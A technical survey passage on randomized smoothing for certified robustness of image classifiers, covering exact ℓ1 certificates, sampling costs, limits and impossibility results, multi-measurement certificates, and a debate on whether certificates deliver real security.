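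Their theory favours cube-shaped noise against ℓ1 attacks. In tests, other cube-shaped densities matched uniform noise after tuning but did not beat it. Against ℓ2 attacks, round densities likewise only matched the Gaussian, and against ℓ∞ attacks they did better than cube- and diamond-shaped ones.

### Exact vote shares for ℓ1 attacks

Running the network on every possible noisy input would eliminate sampling error, but this is infeasible with independent noise on thousands of pixels. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) replaces additive noise with a scheme that needs only a few thousand runs.

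For each pixel value between 0 and 1, the scheme draws a split point uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 1/2. A split point below 1 cuts the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals, and the pixel takes the value at the centre of the interval that contains it. For example, a pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.4 if the split point is 0.8, and 0.6 if the split point is 0.2. If the split point is above 1, the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its original value.

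The certificate has a short proof. An attack that changes pixel i by δ_i alters the noisy pixel only if the split point falls between the old value and the new one, which has probability |δ_i|/(2λ). The probability that at least one noisy pixel changes is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), so no class's vote share can change by more than that. The same limit holds for uniform noise on a cube.

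The probabilities can be added up even when the split points are dependent, so Levine and Feizi draw one random number and add a fixed offset to it for each split point, wrapping around at 2λ. An image file has pixel values in steps of 1/255, so only 510λ outcomes are possible. Running the network on all of them gives the exact vote shares. At σ = 3.5 (where σ = λ/√3, as for uniform noise), this takes 3,091 runs instead of 100,000. On CIFAR-10, the time per image fell from 13.44 seconds to 0.41.

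The offsets matter because if every pixel had the same split point, the whole image would turn grey whenever that point exceeded 1, which happens 92% of the time at σ = 3.5.

Additive uniform noise doesn't allow this shortcut. In Levine and Feizi's two-pixel example, both pixels get the same noise value, drawn from between −0.5 and 0.5. The base classifier returns A when the first noisy pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The difference is always 0.6 at (0.8, 0.2), so A gets every vote there, but it is always 0.2 at (0.6, 0.4), where A gets none. The ℓ1 distance between the inputs is 0.4, and with independent noise A would have kept at least 60% of the votes at the second input.

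Levine and Feizi repeated Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, matching their figures to within 1.5 points, and added their own method. The certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method on CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 70.5 | 58.4 | 43.2 | 26.0 | 17.1 |
| Uniform noise, stability training | 71.1 | 60.4 | 47.1 | 38.6 | 27.1 |
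| Exact splitting | 72.3 | 63.1 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 33.6 |
| Exact splitting, stability training | 71.2 | 61.0 | 49.4 | 42.7 | 36.5 |

Their method also did better on ImageNet at all three noise levels they tried. They separated two sources of the gain by testing a version with independent split points and sampled votes. At medium noise levels, that version did about as well as uniform noise, so the improvement came from exact counting. Exact shares remove the Clopper–Pearson margin and give the true p_B, so a class can win with less than half the votes. At high noise levels, the network itself became more accurate. With additive uniform noise at σ = 3.5, 92% of the noisy pixels fall in a range of values that carry no information about the original pixel, and the network has to learn to ignore the whole range, whereas under splitting the only uninformative value is 0.5.

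The guarantee covers attacked images whose pixel values also lie on the 255 steps. Any attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file must meet this condition.

### Using the limits of the pixel range

An attacked image must also keep its pixels between 0 and 1, or the defender can detect it immediately. Voracek and Hein (2023) use this constraint to derive new ℓ1 formulas in *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*. They report significant improvements with the same classifier and noise.

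The overlap formula for uniform noise shows where such a gain can come from. The ordinary radius is computed for an attacker who puts the whole ℓ1 budget on one pixel. But no pixel can move by more than 1, so the attacker has to change at least four pixels to use a budget of 4. This does less damage. At σ = 3.5, moving one pixel by 4 would uncover 33.0% of the noise cube, while moving four pixels by 1 uncovers 29.1%. A vote share of 0.83 therefore certifies a radius of about 4.66 instead of 4. Pixels that start near the middle of the range can move by only about half as much, which reduces the damage further.

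### What sampling costs

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that speed, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take 42 hours for each noise level, and 500 ImageNet images take 15 hours.

The remedy that weakens the guarantee least is to stop sampling once the answer is clear. Checking the count repeatedly would invalidate a Clopper–Pearson bound, but a confidence sequence is a series of bounds that all hold at once, so the procedure may stop at any time. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed a 2024 method of this kind by Voráček. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and noise-trained networks, it took 24.9 seconds per image, compared with 123.5 for the standard procedure. Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 was 45.6%, compared with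 45.4%.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the guarantee for each input with one that holds on average. It runs the computationally intensive certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images, then picks a threshold that the network's confidence on one noisy copy rarely exceeds for the images the certificate rejected. At test time, an input passes if the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds the threshold. On average over future inputs, an input whose label the attack has changed passes at most 5% of the time.

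The Gaussian worst-case formula makes this hold under attack. An attack of ℓ2 length r can raise an approval rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) to at most 5%, so the threshold must hold the approval rate on clean images to this lower value. With σ = 0.5, that value is 2.7% for r = 0.14 but only 0.08% for r = 0.75. A few hundred images are too few to verify a rate that small, so the basic method certifies nothing at r = 0.75.

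For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the number of network runs per image fell from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 are used to choose the label. Certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5% at radius 0.14, and from 47.6% to 28.0% at radius 0.5. The 5% error rate is an average, so the rate can be higher for particular classes. A user who needs more certified images can run the full certificate on those that the quick test rejects, which takes 829 runs on average at radius 0.14.

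Lin and colleagues go further and replace the noisy votes with a calculation. Their method runs the network once and approximates its response to noise as linear, which gives a Gaussian distribution over the output scores. The Laplace bridge, an approximation unrelated to Laplace noise, converts this into a Dirichlet distribution over lists of class probabilities. The method then draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound from them. This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the time for a small network drops from 691 seconds to 1.4.

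The reported ℓ1 accuracies are far above any in the tables. With uniform noise on CIFAR-10, they are 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3.0, and on ImageNet they are 71.6% and 49.9%. They are not certificates in the Neyman–Pearson sense, because the bound covers the error of sampling from the Dirichlet distribution but not the error of replacing the network by a straight line and its scores by the bridge. The theory also assumes Gaussian noise.

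The paper's own baselines give a reason for doubt. Its networks are trained without noise, and ordinary sampling on such networks certifies 10.2% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ1 radius 0.5 under uniform noise, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The ℓ2 results show the same conflict at radius 0, where the certificate only has to establish a majority. At σ = 0.5, sampling finds a correct majority for 8.4% of the images, while the new method reports one for 85.4%. A sample of 100,000 votes determines a class's vote share to within about half a percentage point. If both rows describe the same kind of network, the calculated votes differ from the smoothed classifier's actual votes.

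### Real numbers and computer numbers

Taking more votes doesn't fix the rounding problem from the previous section, because the failure probability η covers only sampling error. The accuracies above for additive noise are therefore not strictly proved, although they would probably change little under the sound procedure of Voráček and Hein.

Levine and Feizi's splitting method avoids the problem. A noisy pixel's value depends only on its split point and on which side of that point the original pixel lies. If the corresponding pixels of two images lie on the same side of every split point, the noisy copies are identical to the last digit, so rounding can't reveal which image they came from. The vote shares are counts of completed runs, so the certificate is exact as long as the network always returns the same label for the same input.

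## What one probability cannot show

A certified radius is exact only for the worst base classifier with a given vote share. The smoothed version of a trained network may keep the same prediction beyond that radius, and how far beyond depends on the shape of the network's decision regions, which a single vote share doesn't determine.

### Sharp boundaries

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* measures the gap for two boundary shapes. Suppose the noise is uniform on an ℓ2 ball of radius r, the rival class occupies a cone with its tip at x, and class A occupies the rest of the space. The most damaging attack of length t moves x along the cone's axis.

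The certificate guarantees A a share of p − w, where w is the fraction of the ball that the shift uncovers. A's share falls that far only if A holds the whole crescent the ball leaves behind and the rival holds the whole crescent it newly covers. A wide cone meets both conditions, so the certificate is exact once the angle between the cone's axis and its surface reaches arccos(t/2r). For t = 0.2r this is 84 degrees, which is almost a flat boundary. A narrower cone covers only part of the new crescent, and A keeps the rest. The gap between A's actual share and the guaranteed share grows as the cone gets sharper. The same holds for a boundary made of two flat pieces that meet at an edge.

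In the limit of an infinitely thin cone, A's true share stays at 1, while the certificate guarantees only 1 − w. With t = 0.2r, w is 13% in two dimensions and 69% in 100. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, w is so close to 100% that the certificate guarantees A a share of practically zero.

Much of this growth comes from scaling the shift with r. A ball with standard deviation σ per coordinate has r = σ√(d + 2), so a shift of 0.2r is about 11σ on CIFAR-10, far more than anyone tries to certify. If we fix the shift at σ instead, w levels off at 38% as d grows, and the certificate guarantees 62%. A's true share is still well above that. In high dimensions, a cone of any fixed angle below 90 degrees contains almost none of the noise before or after this shift, so A's true share stays near 100%.

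The paper also proposes a test for such gaps on real networks, which compares vote shares under balls of two sizes. If the certificate is exact at the certified radius, the rival owns the whole newly covered crescent. That crescent takes up so much of the space just outside the ball that A's share must fall when the ball grows slightly. A share that rises is therefore a sign that the classifier is more robust than its certificate. (The paper states the test for shifts of any length, but beyond the certified radius A's share can rise even when the certificate is exact.)

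On three CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues trained with uniform noise, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images when the noise radius grew by 0.05. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because sampling error alone would produce a rise about half the time if the two shares were almost equal. The test also doesn't measure how much the two shares differ.

### The impossibility theorem

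Sufficiently wide noise certifies any radius, because the smoothed classifier then gives the same answer everywhere. A theorem that limits the radius therefore has to assume that the noise preserves some information about the input. Yang and colleagues state this assumption for any smoothing scheme, meaning any rule that assigns a noise distribution to each input. The noise may even change arbitrarily from one input to the next. A scheme is useful, with constants R, s and a, if it meets two conditions:

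1. If x and y are less than R apart, every region with probability at least 1/2 + s under the noise at x has probability at least 1/2 under the noise at y.
2. If x and y are at least 1 apart, some region has probabilities under the two noise distributions that differ by at least a.

The first condition says that a vote share of 1/2 + s certifies a radius of R. The second says that some base classifier can tell distant inputs apart after the noise. The theorem then states that there are constants c and K such that, whenever s/a < c,

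R ≤ K (s/a)^(1/4) / C,

where C is the norm's cotype constant, a number from the geometry of normed spaces. It compares the length of a sum of vectors with random signs to the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. In the ℓ∞ norm, the d vectors that each change one pixel by 1 add up to a vector of length 1 whatever their signs, while the root of their summed squares is √d. C is therefore at least √d. Distances between probability distributions don't allow such cheap sums, and the mismatch limits any scheme that turns inputs into distributions.

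For the ℓp norm, the p-th root of the summed p-th powers of the changes, the bound becomes

R ≤ constant × min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

The second factor, without the unknown constant, is:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ4 | 0.134 | 0.051 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.018 | 0.0026 |

The two conditions conflict for Gaussian noise, for example. Two images that differ by 1 in a single pixel are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so the second condition applies to them. With a = 0.1 and s = 0.1, it requires σ to be at most 3.98. Changing every pixel by R moves the input an ℓ2 distance of R√d, which the first condition limits to σΦ⁻¹(0.6) = 0.253σ. Together, the conditions give R ≤ 1.01/√d, which is 4.6 pixel steps on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet.

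The second condition covers every pair of distant inputs, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild because any base classifier may do the distinguishing. Under the ℓ∞ norm, these pairs include images that differ in one pixel, which an image classifier has no need to tell apart. Cohen and colleagues argue that a picture enlarged from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 tolerates four times as much noise. Since √d also grows fourfold, the ℓ∞ radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, is the same for both. If this continued at ever higher resolutions, the ℓ∞ radius would never shrink. The theorem would not rule this out, because the noise would eventually hide single-pixel changes and violate the second condition. Experiments give little sign of such a gain so far. Yang and colleagues report that the ℓ1 radii at which they get useful accuracy are of the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

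The theorem also requires s/a < c, so it limits the radius only at vote shares fairly close to one half. It gives no values for c and K, so we can't use it to compute a limit for a particular image size.

Yang and colleagues summarize two other papers from 2020 with related conclusions. Blum and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any noise that certifies robustness in an ℓp norm with p > 2 must be large in each coordinate. Kumar and colleagues prove that certain families of noise can't certify robustness to ℓ∞ attacks without losing a factor that grows with the dimension.

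Yang and colleagues name two ways around their theorem. The first is to collect more information about the base classifier than one vote share. An existing algorithm based on f-divergences does this by computing many averages of the classifier's output, but it is about 100 times slower. The second is to use the fact that there are several classes, because the theorem concerns only two. Current methods don't benefit from the extra classes, since they bound the top two separately and the theorem applies to each bound. Most later work has taken the first approach.

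### Several measured probabilities

The original Neyman–Pearson lemma allows for one measured share. Herman Chernoff and Henry Scheffé published a generalization in 1952 that allows for several. Suppose we know that A has a share of at least p₁ under a noise density P₁ and at least p₂ under another density P₂, both centred at x. The worst-case classifier returns A where

Q(z) < κ₁P₁(z) + κ₂P₂(z),

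with κ₁ and κ₂ chosen so that both shares come out right. The proof is the same as before, with the weighted sum in place of κP. Any classifier that matches both measurements also matches the first one, so the second measurement can only raise the guaranteed share.

In the four-cell example, A has a share of 0.8 under P₁, and the worst case leaves it with 0.45 under Q. Suppose we also measure a share of 0.85 under a second noise:

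| Cell | P₁ | P₂ | Q | Old worst case | New worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | all | all |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | all | all |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | half | 10% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | none | 80% |

The last two columns give the part of each cell that the classifier assigns to A. The old worst case would give A a share of only 0.65 under P₂, so the second measurement rules it out. For the new worst case, κ₁ = κ₂ = 1. Cells 1 and 2 lie below the threshold and cells 3 and 4 are ties, which the adversary splits so that the two shares are 0.8 and 0.85. A's guaranteed share under Q is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.03 + 0.32 = 0.65, so the shift that failed before is now certified.

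The smoothed classifier still predicts under P₁. We use P₂ only to learn about f when computing the certificate, so the extra measurement does not reduce accuracy, whereas wider noise usually does.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* proves that, for any ordinary decision boundary and uniform noise on a cube, finitely many extra noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as we like to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. The proof divides the space into small cubes and measures A's share in each one. Cutting each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions in half already gives 2^3072 cubes, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable method. Far fewer distributions can be enough if we know something about the boundary. For example, if we know that it is a cone with its tip at x, uniform noise on two balls of different sizes determines its angle, which makes the certificate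 exact.

Computation is another obstacle, because we have to find the weights κ₁, κ₂, …, and testing each choice of weights requires integrals over thousands of dimensions. With Gaussian noise, symmetry around the attack direction reduces the integrals to two dimensions. With n uniform noise distributions, there are at most 2ⁿ candidate regions to try. The paper leaves a working implementation to future research.

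### Gradients

The gradient of A's vote share at x is another useful measurement. It gives the direction in which the share rises fastest, and the rate. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* uses it for Gaussian noise, where we can estimate it from the same noisy copies of x that we use to estimate the share.

Take σ = 1, and let s be the coordinate of the noise in the direction of the attack. For an attack of length t, the ratio Q/P is e^(ts − t²/2). The generalized lemma adds a term for the gradient, so the worst-case classifier returns A where this exponential curve lies below a straight line κ₁ + κ₂s. That happens on a single interval, from w₂ to w₁. A's worst region is therefore a slab between two parallel planes, and no longer a half-space. If m is the length of the gradient, the ℓ2 radius t satisfies

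Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p_A, φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = m and Φ(w₁ − t) − Φ(w₂ − t) = 1/2.

The paper prints the second equation with its two terms swapped. With that order, A's share would at first rise during the attack, so an implementation should use the version above.

The largest possible gradient at a share of 0.8 is φ(Φ⁻¹(0.8)) = 0.28. The radius for p_A = 0.8 then depends on the measured gradient as follows:

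| Gradient length | ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27σ |
| 0.14 | 1.01σ |
| 0.28 | 0.84σ |

The last row gives the ordinary radius, because only a linear classifier has the largest possible gradient. When the gradient is zero, the rival's votes lie symmetrically on both sides of x, so the attacker gains some only by losing others.

Estimating the whole gradient vector would take about 10 billion noisy copies for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. The ℓ2 radius requires only the gradient's length, and the ℓ1 radius only its largest entry. The paper estimates these from 200,000 copies on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. The gain in certified accuracy against ℓ2 attacks was marginal, either because the gradients of the real classifiers were close to the maximum or because the confidence bounds were too wide to show otherwise.

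The gains were significant for ℓ1 attacks and for ℓ2 attacks on the red channel alone. The gradient of an image classifier usually spreads over many pixels, so A's share changes slowly along any one axis, which the certificate can now take into account. Uniform noise still gave higher ℓ1 accuracy but does poorly against ℓ2 attacks. The gradient method did reasonably well against both.

The paper also shows why the impossibility theorem can't extend to certificates that use derivatives. A Gaussian-smoothed vote share equals its Taylor series at x everywhere, so its derivatives at x determine its value at every input. Knowing all of them would therefore give the true certified region for every norm. The result shows only what is possible in principle, because even the first derivative is hard to measure.

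### Double sampling

A second noise distribution is cheaper to use than a gradient. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the first distribution is a generalized Gaussian with density proportional to

‖ε‖₂^(−2k) exp(−‖ε‖₂²/(2σ′²)), where σ′ = σ√(d/(d − 2k)).

The second is the same density restricted to a ball of radius T around the input. The factor σ′ keeps the average squared length of the noise the same as for an ordinary Gaussian, but k changes how much the length varies. An ordinary Gaussian sample on ImageNet has length close to 388σ every time. With k = d/2 − 4, the value Li and colleagues use there, the length varies as widely, relative to its average, as that of a Gaussian in eight dimensions, so many samples are much shorter than 388σ.

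The second density is a constant multiple of the first inside the ball and zero outside. The weighted threshold is therefore one multiple of P inside the ball and another outside, so the problem splits into two ordinary knapsack problems, one for each region. Suppose the ball contains half of the noise, the classifier returns A everywhere inside it, and A's overall probability is 0.6. Then 0.5 of that probability lies inside the ball and 0.1 outside, and the adversary can rearrange only the 0.1.

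The main theorem assumes concentration, meaning that f returns A everywhere on the ball of radius T except on a set of probability zero. T is chosen so that the ball holds a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise, which makes T roughly σ√d. For large d and k between d/2 − 15 and d/2, double sampling then certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d, which is 1.1σ for CIFAR-10 and 7.8σ for ImageNet. This corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ at any image size, whereas the ℓ∞ radius certified from one vote share shrinks like 1/√d.

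But the assumption is very strong. If f returns A almost everywhere within T of x, then smoothing with uniform noise on a ball of radius T/2 gives a classifier whose answer can't change within T/2 of x, because every noisy copy stays inside the larger ball. T/2 is about 0.5σ√d, 25 times the radius in the theorem. No finite number of votes can establish the assumption. At the confidence level Li and colleagues use, a rival class may still hold 0.015% of the noise on the ball even if 50,000 copies drawn from it all vote for A. In their simulations, this uncertainty quickly suppressed the radius's √d growth, although the radius remained larger than the ordinary one.

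The numerical procedure searches for the radius by bisection. For each candidate radius, it finds the two weights by two more bisections, which need only one-dimensional integrals. Sampling gives an interval for each share, so the procedure searches those intervals for the pair of shares that gives A the lowest guaranteed share. It handles integration errors and unfinished searches conservatively, so they can only weaken the certificate.

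The experiments compared this method with the ordinary certificate on the same classifiers, using 100,000 votes for each. Double sampling spent half of its votes on each distribution. For ImageNet networks trained to give consistent answers under noise, the certified accuracies over 1,000 test images, in per cent, were:

| ℓ2 radius | One share | Two shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| 1.0 | 36.8 | 39.3 |
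| 2.0 | 19.1 | 22.6 |
| 3.0 | 8.5 | 10.4 |

The gains were similar on CIFAR-10 and larger on MNIST. There the second distribution was a slightly narrower generalized Gaussian, because fewer inputs satisfied the concentration assumption.

These comparisons use generalized Gaussian noise in both columns. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise with the best training methods and a single vote share does as well or slightly better. They expect training designed for their certificate to change this. So far, adding a second vote share through double sampling has made a measurable difference but hasn't raised the best certified accuracy.

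### Smoother networks and tighter counting

The worst-case classifier switches abruptly from A to the rival at a plane, which a network with smoothly varying scores can't do. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) therefore assume that A's score is L-Lipschitz, so it changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance. The smoothed classifier then averages scores between 0 and 1 instead of counting votes, and in the worst case A's score falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/L.

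With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the ramp is about 2σ wide. When the average score is one half, an attacker can lower it at a rate of at most 2.81 per unit of distance, compared with 3.32 for an abrupt switch, so the Lipschitz radius is larger. This advantage disappears when the noise is much wider than the ramp or the average is close to 1.

The new radius is a guarantee only if L is a proven bound, and the proven bounds for ordinary networks are too large to be useful. For a ResNet-110 trained with σ = 0.5, multiplying the bounds for the separate layers gives 9.7 billion. A search for the steepest nearby slope finds about 19, but it may miss a steeper one. Delattre and colleagues therefore present their accuracy curves as approximations that help explain why smoothed classifiers are more robust than their certificates guarantee. Their estimate comes closer to the accuracy they measured under attack.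 But they note that a stronger attack would have lowered the measured accuracy, so part of the apparent gap may be due to a weak attack.

For a LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, the two figures are 6 and 4.8. The proven bound is usable here but helps only a little. With L = 6 and σ = 0.12, it lowers the maximum rate at an average of one half by about 7%.

Delattre and colleagues also give a fully valid certificate that uses the runner-up's share. Any class could be the runner-up, so bounding each one separately requires splitting the failure probability among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some earlier papers divided it by only two, which Delattre and colleagues disprove with a counterexample. Their procedure uses the first 100 votes to merge the unlikely classes into one group, then bounds the top class, the runner-up and a few groups separately. This usually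 leaves three to five bounds instead of 1,000.

If a group gets none of 10,000 votes, the upper bound on its share is 0.0008 when a failure probability of 0.001 is split among four bounds, and 0.0014 when it is split among 1,000. On ImageNet, the procedure kept most of the ordinary method's advantage at small radii and most of the advantage of separate bounds for every class at large radii.

### Are certificates worth having?

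Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security, an objection that better certificates wouldn't answer. The certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of answer, though papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already altered an input, the classifier can certify the wrong answer just as it would certify the right one, so a user can't tell from the certificate whether anyone has tampered with the input.

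Cullen and colleagues add that certificates may do harm. A user who hears "guarantee" may drop other protections, even though the guarantee doesn't cover rotations or other attacks outside the norm bound. An attacker who sees the radius also learns where not to search. They would show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, and they describe current guarantees as possibly "more security theater than actual security".

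The strongest reply is that a certificate can protect against an attack without detecting it. Suppose the classifier receives an altered input x′ and certifies a radius R around it. If the attacker's change was shorter than R, the original input lies within R of x′, so the smoothed classifier gives both the same answer. Any wrong answer is therefore either the classifier's own mistake on the original input or the result of a change at least R long. Over a whole test set, certified accuracy is thus a lower bound on accuracy under attack, apart from sampling and rounding errors.

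Knowing the radius is also of limited use to an attacker. It can save some searching, but it doesn't reduce how far the attacker has to move the input, and anyone with a copy of the network can calculate the radius.

Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant if the attacker's budget is known to be below the certified radius. Their objection is strongest when nothing holds the attacker to such a budget. A sticker that changes 1,000 pixel values by 100 steps each has an ℓ2 length of 12.4, more than three times the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify with Gaussian noise at σ = 1.
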